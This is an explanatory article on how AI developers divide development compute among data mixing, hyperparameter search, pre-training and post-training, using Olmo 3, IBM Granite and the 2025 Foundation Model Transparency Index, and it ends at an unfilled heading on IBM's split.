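# How AI developers divide compute among data work, tuning, pre-training and post-training, and whether they should disclose it

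## What development compute is and how its shares are calculated

A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Training one occupies hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), for weeks or months. The run that produces the released model is usually the smaller part of the computing used in development. The rest goes to cleaning and choosing data, searching for good training settings, failed runs and models that are never released. This division bears on how much energy AI development consumes and how cheaply a rival who already knows what works could build an equivalent model. Few developers publish the figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 points of disclosure and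 found that training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

*Development compute* is all the computing that goes into building a model or a family of models. Part of it is the *final training run*, which directly produced the released weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the finished model. The rest is *experimental compute*: trials, searches, failed runs, unreleased models, and *ablations*, which are experiments that change or remove one ingredient to measure its effect. Development compute does not include answering users' requests after release, which engineers call inference or serving. Some papers use "development" for only the experimental part, so a "development share" of 80% can mean that the final run took the other 20%.

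### From raw data to release

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published the data, code and training logs of its Olmo 3 language models, so their development is easy to follow from start to finish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the models, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports how many GPU-hours this took. The larger of the two sizes has 32 billion parameters, or weights.

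The team started with web pages, code repositories and academic PDFs. It removed duplicates, converted the PDFs to plain text and ended up with about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This kind of filtering can run largely on ordinary processors. But for the later stages, the team also used models to write synthetic training examples and discard practice problems that had become too easy, which together took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer.

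Developers also spend compute on *data mixing*, choosing the proportions of sources such as web text, code and mathematics in the training data, and on *hyperparameter search*, trying out settings that are fixed before a run starts, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Full-size trials would take too much compute, so developers run most of them on *proxy models*, small models used to predict how a choice will work at full size. The largest small-scale experiments behind Olmo 3's base model used 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Models that small often score no better than chance on hard benchmarks, so the team had to assemble a set of tests that would show differences between them.

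In the next stage, *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The team trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, using 512 GPUs for about 9.5 days and 1,024 GPUs for another 35. The team then finished the base model in two short stages. The first, mid-training, used 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material, and the team ran it twice in parallel and merged the results. The second, an extension stage, taught the model to handle long documents.

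*Post-training* shapes a model's behaviour and skills. For Olmo 3, it consisted of fine-tuning on worked examples, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. Final runs are harder to separate from experiments at this stage. For fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates, running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and merged two of the resulting models. Morrison and colleagues therefore count two runs in the final total, which leaves the other two as experiments.

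Reinforcement learning also overlaps with serving. One group of GPUs generates answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each for Olmo 3's reasoning models, while another updates the weights. Generating those answers is the same work as serving a user, but it counts as development compute because the answers go into training and no customer receives them.

Evaluation uses compute throughout development. After the fine-tuning sweep, the Olmo team spent about 12 hours testing, merging and confirming the result. Technical failures also use compute, and at least one of the roughly five days of final reinforcement learning went to stability problems. If a run crashes and then resumes, the compute lost is usually included in the final-run total, whereas a run that the team abandons counts as experimental compute. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Aditya Prasad,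 a researcher on the Granite language models, refers to "thousands of experiments" behind the released versions.

### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, and the number of FLOP measures how much computation was performed. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether or not it is busy. Dollar figures either come from company accounts or are calculated by multiplying GPU-hours by a rental price.

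Outsiders can often estimate the FLOP of a pre-training run without knowing anything about the hardware:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, since some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, uses the formula to compare models and credits it to Kaplan and colleagues (2020). The research group Epoch AI does the same calculation layer by layer for a much smaller model. It multiplies 3.1 × 10⁸ forward-pass operations per token by three to include the backward pass, then by 7.5 billion tokens, to get about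 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

IBM's Granite 3.0 8B provides a check on the formula. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM reports 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 832,102 GPU-hours and a measured throughput of 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per GPU-hour. The two figures agree within 2%, but they may not be independent, since engineers commonly calculate throughput from tokens processed and the same factor of six. The European Commission's guidelines on AI models accept estimates based on either architecture or hardware, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Outsiders cannot use the architecture-based method for experimental compute because they do not know the parameter and token counts of unpublished trials.

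GPU-hours don't convert directly into FLOP because chips rarely work at full speed. *Utilization* is the useful arithmetic a chip performs as a share of its theoretical maximum. Nvidia's H100, the chip used to train both Olmo 3 and Granite 3.0, peaks at about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit format, and IBM's throughput for Granite works out at 19% of that. Ettinger and colleagues report 41% for the larger Olmo 3 model while training is running smoothly. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens need about 780,000 GPU-hours. The days and GPU counts they give for pre-training come to 977,000 GPU-hours, including crashes and restarts, so average utilization was about 33%.

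Utilization is lower in reinforcement learning. In Morrison and colleagues' logs, the GPUs that update the weights sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers to arrive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% utilization for pre-training and fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the body of the article and 1–10% in its appendix, which suggests that these inputs are rough.

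To turn FLOP into money they use this conversion:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The bracket is what one GPU achieves in an hour, so the division yields GPU-hours.

Suppose a model has 40 billion active parameters (N) and is trained on 6 trillion tokens (D). Ignoring post-training, the final run takes 6 × N × D = 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilization, performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. The final run therefore takes 1 million GPU-hours, which cost $2 million at $2 an hour. Suppose the experiments took another 4 million GPU-hours at 20% utilization. Lower utilization is realistic for experiments because they involve waiting between runs, debugging and failed jobs.

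| | GPU-hours | Utilization | FLOP | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 1 million | 40% | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | $2 million |
| Experiments | 4 million | 20% | 2.88 × 10²⁴ | $8 million |
| Final run's share | 20% | | 33% | 20% |

So the final run is a fifth or a third of this project, depending on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Assuming the same utilization for all the work hides this difference. IBM multiplied all 7.7 million GPU-hours of Granite 3.0 development by a single throughput, so its 8B run comes to 11% of the total in either unit. If everything else had run at half that throughput, the 8B run would have been nearly 20% of the FLOP.

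The hourly price cancels out of a share if it applies equally to the numerator and the denominator, but it does not cancel in outside estimates. Denain and Wu use the formula to compute the cost of final runs, at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, and divide it by the spending that companies reported. Halving the assumed utilization would double their estimate of the final run's share.

### Choosing the total

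Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, using 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. They add that the team had already worked out the recipe on smaller models. At the same price, the 8.3 million GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues logged for the whole Olmo 3 family, including experiments, would cost nearly $17 million. Both kinds of total are valid, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which kind it is based on.

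Developers usually build models in families whose members share work. Olmo 3's reasoning and instruction-following versions, for example, share a base model that took 1.12 million GPU-hours at the larger size. Including all of those hours in each version's total counts them twice. Shared experiments are harder to assign. If the invented project also included a smaller model whose final run took 250,000 GPU-hours, and the same 4 million GPU-hours of experiments served both models, final runs would make up 24% of the family's GPU-hours. Splitting the experiments equally would make the final run 33% of the larger model's total and 11% of the smaller one's. Splitting them in proportion to each final run's GPU-hours would make it 24% for both.

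A proportional rule always gives every model in a family the family's share, so it cannot show that one model needed more experimentation than another. IBM used a rule of this kind for Granite 3.0 8B, applying the model's percentage of final pre-training hours to shared work such as data processing. This put the model's cost at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. The run is about 20% of that cost, compared with 11% when the total is the whole family's GPU-hours.

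A total can also cover a year instead of a project. A project total runs from the first trial to release, so it depends on which trial is counted as the first. A year's total is easier to take from the accounts, but it includes basic research, abandoned models and preparation for later releases. Denain and Wu allow for the lag between spending and release by comparing each spending period with models released one quarter later.

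Accounting practice can also change the total. Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost amortized, or spread, over "multiple years". Epoch guessed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion, for a combined $5 billion. It combined the two categories because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company separated them. Had it guessed three years, the total would have been $6 billion and the final runs' share would have been a sixth smaller.

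The shares also depend on whether computing done elsewhere is counted. Morrison and colleagues exclude the synthetic data work on Frontier from their percentages because an hour on its AMD chips is not comparable with an hour on an H100. Adding those hours anyway would lower the final runs' share of the total from 18% to 11%. Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", makes it harder still to decide what to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists three sources of compute: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its outputs. If the teacher is itself a product, its training may already be counted in another model's total.

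### Splits by team and by stage

A developer's *compute allocation* is the percentage split of its development compute, which can be by stage of work or by team. The question in the transparency index is about teams: how a company allocates compute "across the teams building and working to release the model". The sample answer gives safety 15%, pre-training 60%, post-training 15%, and infrastructure and reliability 5%. A company with no clear allocation may report an estimate for the past year instead, so two companies' percentages can be shares of different kinds of total.

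IBM divided its compute by activity into data mixture, hyperparameter tuning, pre-training, post-training and miscellaneous, and Stanford CRFM awarded the point. These categories do not correspond to teams. A pre-training team runs mixture trials, hyperparameter searches and ablations as well as the long final run. A split by team would count all of this work under that team, while IBM's categories spread it across at least three of them. IBM says its model safety group has 26% of the model team's headcount, but its compute answer has no category for safety. The group's GPU-hours may be counted under post-training or miscellaneous, but readers cannot tell which.

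A team's allocation can also be a quota set in advance, and some of it may go unused, whereas a split by stage normally measures the compute used. To convert one into the other, a developer would need job logs that show who launched each run and what it was for.

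## What data work and hyperparameter search involve and cost

Nobody can calculate in advance how a data mixture or a learning rate will affect a finished model, so developers train models and compare them. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters that differed only in data mixture. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the worst scored 18.9 and the best 33.5. A developer who chose a mixture this way would release one model and count the other 63 runs as experimental compute. Proxy models are meant to avoid most of that compute.

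### Finding a data mixture

The usual approach is to train many small models on different mixtures and use the results to predict how other mixtures would do. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the version that the Allen Institute for AI used for Olmo 3. The team divides the data into domains, such as web pages on one topic or code in one programming language, and then works in four steps:

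1. Train a "swarm" of small proxy models, each on a different random mixture, and measure how well each one predicts the correct answers to benchmark questions.
2. Fit a formula that predicts this result from the proportions.
3. Use the formula to find the proportions with the best predicted result.
4. Train a larger model on that mixture to check the prediction.

For a single benchmark task, the formula is

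predicted error = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

where p₁ to pₘ are the proportions of the m domains. The more negative a domain's coefficient a, the more the error falls as that domain's proportion grows. The formula has m + 1 unknowns (c and the m coefficients), so fitting it takes at least m + 1 proxy runs. Chen and colleagues recommend at least three times that many, which for 24 domains means 75 runs.

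The mixture with the best predicted result may require more data than exists. If code makes up 5% of the available data but 40% of the mixture, training on as many tokens as the whole collection holds repeats each piece of code eight times. Heavy repetition harms the model, so the team allows at most four passes over any domain. It also penalises mixtures that stray far from each domain's share of the available data. Without the penalty, the mixture with the best predicted result did not produce the best 1-billion-parameter model.

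Each Olmix proxy model has 30 million parameters and trains on 3 billion tokens, which takes 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Training 75 of them takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. To check a mixture, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about as much compute as 1,100 proxies.

Developers also have to repeat the search because datasets change during a project. Chen and colleagues simulated five changes, such as adding code or splitting scientific papers by topic, which took the number of domains from 24 to 64. Repeating the full search after each change required 832 proxy runs in total. Freezing the proportions among unaffected domains cut this to 216 and kept 95% of the improvement. A version with 272 runs produced a mixture that needed only a third as many training steps to match the performance of the natural proportions.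 Those 272 runs used about a quarter of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter check run. The mixture saved two-thirds of that run's compute, so training a single model of that size would save more compute than the search used.

### How the cost of mixing methods compares

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), an early method for choosing data proportions, used only two small models. It trained a reference model of 280 million parameters on default proportions, then a second model of the same size whose mixture changed during training. At each step, it raised the proportion of the domains where the second model's errors were furthest behind the first's. It then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the average of these proportions over the run. The large model took 75,000 steps to match the accuracy that the default mixture gave after 200,000, and the two small runs together took 8%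 of the FLOP used to train it.

Both small models trained for as many steps as the large one, so this method needs more compute as training runs grow longer. Liu and colleagues note that a proxy for a model like Llama 3 could need up to 15 trillion tokens. They instead trained 512 models with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each and fitted decision trees to the results. They estimate that this took about 2% of the compute needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. For the same total compute, training more proxies worked better than training each one for longer. For example, 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

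The 2% figure may be too low. Chen and colleagues found in the public code that the proxies have closer to 15 million parameters. The difference probably comes from embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which Liu and colleagues leave out of their parameter counts. If all 15 million parameters took part in the arithmetic, the search would use roughly 30% as much compute as the target run.

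Ye, Liu and colleagues introduced the exponential formula that Olmix later adapted in *Data Mixing Laws* (2024). To apply it to larger models, they combined it with *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and length of training. They used one law to predict the results of longer runs from short ones and another to predict the results of larger models from small ones, then fitted the mixing formula to those predictions. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on their chosen mixture performed about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

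*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) combines model size, training tokens and domain proportions in a single formula. Fitting the formula took 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, four times as much as the 7-billion-parameter run the researchers used to test it. They then found that 10 to 20 mixtures were enough for a good fit, far fewer than they had trained.

*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) gets more information from each proxy model by training it on an extreme mixture, in which nearly every domain is either absent or at its maximum. With 288 domains, proxies trained on extreme mixtures gave better predictions than twice as many trained on ordinary random mixtures. Most of the ordinary mixtures were so close to the natural proportions that their proxies' results hardly differed.

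| Method | Proxy runs | Proxy parameters | Tokens per proxy | Target run | Search as share of target run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi, Xie and colleagues | 2 | 280 million | same as target | 8 billion parameters | 8% |
| RegMix, Liu and colleagues | 512 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens | 2% |
| Data mixing laws, Ye and colleagues | 80 | 70–410 million | 30 billion (assumed) | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | about 570% |
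| Joint scaling law, Shukor and colleagues | 160 | 412 million–1.4 billion | 4–46 billion | 7 billion parameters, 150 billion tokens | about 400% |
| Olmix, 24 domains, Chen and colleagues | 75 | 30 million | 3 billion | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 7% |
| LinMix, 24 domains, Baniecki and colleagues | 512 | 30 million | 1 billion | 1 billion parameters, 32 billion tokens | 48% |
| LinMix, 288 domains, Baniecki and colleagues | 1,024 | 60 million | 2 billion | 1 billion parameters, 32 billion tokens | about 380% |

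Xie and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report their own percentages, and the rest are calculated from the run sizes and FLOP counts in the papers. The table's entry for the data mixing laws is based on the assumption that each run used 30 billion tokens, as in the smaller experiments of Ye and colleagues.

Some newer methods need even less compute. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements taken throughout each proxy run, not just at its end. It outperformed RegMix while using only 128 proxies, a quarter of RegMix's proxy compute. *Chameleon* (2025) describes a method that trains a single proxy and uses about a hundredth of the compute needed for the data mixing laws. *FastMix* (2026) reports cutting search time from hundreds of GPU-hours to nearly one.

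The percentages in the table are a poor guide to large commercial models because the target runs are so small. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same formula. Even the 1,024-proxy LinMix swarm would add less than 0.1% to that. If a developer could rely on proxies this small, choosing a mixture would use almost none of a large project's compute.

### Whether small proxies can be trusted

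All of these savings depend on mixtures ranking in roughly the same order on the proxy as on the full-size model. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of the field, states this assumption for one family of methods. Liu and colleagues tested it by using their small models to predict the ranking of 64 mixtures, then training a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders was 0.97, where 1 would mean they were identical. Shukor and colleagues fitted their formula on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of models with 3 and 7 billion. The simpler version of the formula was off by 0.3% to 4.5% on average, depending on the domain.

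Other results suggest that proxies can be too small. Chen and colleagues trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same set of mixtures and compared how the two ranked the mixtures. The rank correlation was about 0.9 for proxies of 15 million parameters or more, but only 0.73 for 1-million-parameter proxies. The best mixture may also depend on model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that, as models grow, the ideal share of knowledge-rich text rises and the shares of mathematics and code fall. If so, small proxies would recommend too much mathematics and code for a larger model, however many proxies the developer trained.

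*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny proxies tend to become inaccurate for difficult skills such as mathematics and code because they have trained too little. It says that many language-model teams train mid-sized proxies on many tokens, which many research institutes cannot afford. Baniecki and colleagues raised their proxy size to 100 million parameters when they added mathematics and code benchmarks. Nvidia's *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) found that results held up when the team shrank its proxies from 350 million to 62 million parameters, but it tested them on general reasoning and social-science questions. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) leaves the question of how large proxies need to be to future work.

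Investigating such doubts by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens for each of 20 mixtures would take 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 90% of the compute used to pre-train the larger Olmo 3 model. None of the methods papers shows how often companies run tests like this. At the throughput IBM measured for Granite, training 75 Olmix proxy models would take about 60 GPU-hours, so such small runs alone cannot explain why IBM attributes 37% of its development compute to data mixture and 17% to tuning.

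The compute that a paper reports for a method also excludes what was used to develop and test it. Training the 64 large models that Liu and colleagues used to check their predictions took about 3,000 times the FLOP they count for the search itself. A company can avoid most of this extra compute by adopting a published method, but not if it invents its own.

In fine-tuning, the search over data can take more compute than the final run, because that run is short. *CausalMix* (2026) describes a search that trained 512 proxies of 0.5 billion parameters, each on 100,000 examples averaging about 4,096 tokens. The search took 5.53 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model once on 100,000 such examples takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the search would take over thirty times as much compute as that run. The team can reuse the results for other datasets without retraining the proxies, which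 would spread the search's compute over more runs.

### Comparing, filtering and generating data

The most direct way to choose datasets for a mix is an ablation that trains the same model on each candidate. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens from different web datasets. The model trained on Nvidia's own Nemotron-CC-HQ averaged 60.1 on ten benchmarks, compared with 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. This spread was larger than the gain from the new model design tested in *Physics of Language Models*. Each run took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 33,000 H100-hours at the 41% utilization of Olmo 3's pre-training.

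Developers can save compute by starting every test from the same partly trained model. For *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 9 trillion tokens once. It then continued training on another 100 billion or 300 billion tokens, with a different mathematics dataset in the mixture each time. A 300-billion-token test takes 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of the compute needed to train the same model from scratch on 1 trillion tokens. Training the shared starting model took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which should count as part of the data work if the model exists only for experiments. If the developer would have trained it anyway, the tests add little compute.

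Filtering takes less compute per token because the model only reads the text. Scoring needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The total depends mainly on the scoring model's size. For 10 trillion tokens, a model with 100 million parameters would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1,400 H100-hours at 41% utilization. One with 8 billion parameters would need 80 times as much, about 110,000 H100-hours, which is more than the compute for three of Nvidia's trillion-token comparison runs.

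To produce synthetic data, a model reads a source text and writes a new version. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model rewrites 1 trillion tokens at about the same length. Reading and writing each take 2 FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of 3.2 × 10²² FLOP. Generating text one token at a time often leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle while data arrives from memory. At 10% utilization, the job would take about 90,000 H100-hours.

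Developers now use filtered and synthetic text on this scale. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the first phase of pre-training used about 15 trillion tokens, of which about 49%, or more than 7 trillion, were filtered and synthetic web text. Developers rarely publish the GPU-hours this work takes. The most useful figure is still the Olmo team's 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, about five times what it took to pre-train the team's larger model, though on different chips.

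*Physics of Language Models* suggests why rewriting training data may be worth the compute. In earlier experiments, a model often could not answer questions about a fact after seeing it 100 times in the same words, but it could answer them when the data expressed the fact in varied ways.

### Searching for hyperparameters

Developers tune the learning rate and the batch size most carefully. The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes before each adjustment to its weights. If the learning rate is too high, training can break down, and if it is too low, the model improves slowly. The simplest way to tune them is a grid search, which tries every combination of a few learning rates and a few batch sizes.

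Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Chinese AI company StepFun, ran an unusually large series of grid searches for *Predictable Scale*. They trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly 1 million Nvidia H800 GPU-hours. That is about as many GPU-hours as the Allen Institute needed to pre-train its 32-billion-parameter model. They trained 120 models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using 120 times the compute of a single such run.

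The results formed a smooth bowl with a flat bottom. Settings near the best combination did almost as well, and the error rose steadily further away. Li and colleagues used the best settings from different model and dataset sizes to fit a pair of formulas, which they call the Step Law:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the best learning rate by 39%. Doubling the training data raises it by 24% and raises the best batch size by 49%. On the 1-billion-parameter test, the formulas' settings gave an error within 0.1% of the lowest in the grid. Settings from four earlier formulas gave errors 0.4% to 1% above the lowest.

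For a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, the Step Law gives a learning rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch of 11 million tokens. The formulas give these values without a search, but the model is 40 times larger than the largest one in the main fitting experiments. The formulas also assume one learning-rate schedule. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) points out that they predict only the peak learning rate, which then falls to a fixed final value. Li and colleagues found that the best peak was lower when the rate instead ended at a tenth of the peak, which is a common choice. A developer using another schedule would have to run at least some new tests.

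*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) instead models batch size with a scaling law that treats the number of training steps and the size of each batch as separate terms. The law correctly recovers how the best batch size grows with the amount of data. The paper cautions that such a law may not generalize well, which limits its use to a developer planning a large run.

*Maximal update parametrization*, or muP, deals with the problem through the model's design instead of a formula fitted to past runs. In a wider layer, each output sums more terms, so the same learning rate changes the output more. muP cancels this effect by rescaling each layer's initial weights and learning rate. With the widely used Adam optimizer, for example, the learning rate in the model's internal layers falls in proportion to width, so a layer 16 times wider gets a sixteenth of the rate. A developer can then tune one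 base learning rate on a narrow proxy and keep it for the wide model.

According to Li and colleagues, the original muP rules cover only changes in width, and later work extended them to depth but also found limits. The rules don't specify how the learning rate should change with the amount or type of data, and they don't predict the batch size. A small muP proxy usually trains on much less data than the final model, so its best learning rate may be wrong for the full run.

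#### A worked example

The cost of a grid search is

search FLOP = settings × repeats × 6 × N × D

where N and D describe the proxy. Suppose a developer plans the 40-billion-parameter run above, which takes 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It tries eight learning rates with each of eight batch sizes on 1-billion-parameter proxies, with 20 training tokens per parameter. It then repeats every run three times with different random starting points to see which differences are real. The table shows what happens if it also moves to a larger proxy and adds a third hyperparameter with four possible values.

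| Search | Runs | Proxy | FLOP | Share of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 settings, one run each | 64 | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 0.5% |
| 64 settings, three runs each | 192 | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.6% |
| Same settings on a larger proxy | 192 | 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 3.7 × 10²³ | 26% |
| A third hyperparameter with four values | 768 | 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 102% |

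Repeating the runs triples the compute, and adding the third hyperparameter quadruples it. Using the larger proxy model multiplies it by 16, because a model four times the size also trains on four times the data.

Few developers would run the entire last grid. Because the error surface is bowl-shaped, they can start with widely spaced values and then test more closely only in the most promising region. They can also tune some settings separately. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that the best learning rate stayed largely the same across mixtures of two data sources. Testing ten mixtures and then eight learning rates takes 18 runs, compared with 80 for every combination.

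### AI systems that choose experiments

The compute a search needs also depends on who decides what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how efficiently AI models and human experts make these decisions on eight open-ended research tasks, in areas that include curating pre-training data and training language models. In each attempt, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt on each task served as the baseline.

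The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On average, its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The multiplier of the best available models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of the compute used, improved more slowly and did not accelerate.

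Several features of the test limit what it implies for a company's budget. The tasks give quick feedback and results that are easy to check, unlike decisions whose effects appear only in a run lasting weeks. Each attempt also ran one experiment at a time on one GPU, so a multiplier of 2 means getting a result in half the time on the same hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that it does not mean half the hardware would be enough. The GPU-hours also exclude the compute used for the model's own reasoning.

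Models do less well when they judge research ideas without running anything. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement among humans was 77%. However, *TASTE* measures agreement with people's opinions, unlike *TasteVal*, which measures whether experiments worked.

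More efficient experiments will not necessarily reduce experimental compute, because a lab could use the gain to run more of them. Jaffe and Sherburn define a researcher's efficiency so that doubling it has the same effect as doubling the compute available for experiments. Published work on data mixing shows how compute can rise even as methods become more efficient. In 2024, Liu and colleagues used about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on a swarm for 17 domains. In 2026, Baniecki and colleagues had a more efficient way of choosing mixtures but used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP on a swarm for 288 domains. The target model had 1 billion parameters in both cases.

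## What companies told the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Methods papers show how much compute one search takes, but only the developer knows how many searches it ran and what else it used its chips for. Very few companies have published this information, mostly in their answers to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the index, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts it.

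### How the index scores compute

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports, and the index team compiled the other six from public documents (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Nine concern compute: the amount used in the final training run, the amount including experiments, the length of the run, the hardware, who provided it, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company allocated compute internally. The cost of building the model is a separate indicator.

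For the allocation indicator, companies need to report each share to only one significant figure, and this rounding can badly distort a split. IBM's five shares would round to 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 110%. The index team's sample answer adds up to 95%, so a company could follow it closely and still leave some of its compute unexplained.

Two members of the team independently scored each answer on whether it supplied the information requested. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved disagreements by discussion. Companies then had a week to respond, and their clarifications and corrections helped raise the average score by almost 10 points. The procedure did not include checking answers against job logs or cloud bills.

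Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* gives Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, a point on the treatment of data workers because the company stated that it does not know how its suppliers treat those workers. The report withholds a point on training objectives because Writer described how it carried out each stage but not why. A point therefore means that the company gave a clear answer, accurate or not.

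The companies earned 26% of the available compute points on average. The table converts the percentages that Wan and colleagues published into points.

| Company | Model | Who wrote the report | Compute points (of 9) | Allocation point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | IBM | 9 | yes |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Writer | 9 | yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | index team | 4 | yes |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | AI21 Labs | 2 | no |
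| Meta | Llama 4 | Meta | 2 | no |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | index team | 1 | no |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Amazon | 1 | no |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Google | 1 | no |
| xAI | Grok 3 | index team | 1 | no |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | index team | 0 | no |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | index team | 0 | no |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | index team | 0 | no |
| OpenAI | o3 | OpenAI | 0 | no |

IBM and Writer account for 18 of the 30 points. Without them, the average falls to 12%. The other companies earned seven of their 12 points for naming their compute provider, which a company can do by stating that it owns its cluster. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used, including for experiments. The index team took DeepSeek's allocation from the company's published documents.

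Wan and colleagues note that the models outsiders believe took the most compute come from the developers that disclose the least about it. IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, and each reports a final run of roughly 10²⁴ FLOP or less. Their compute splits may not resemble those of a company training at a much larger scale.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) appears to be the latest edition as of early December 2026. The companies chose their flagship models as of May 2025, so even the newest answers describe models well over a year old.

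### IBM's split

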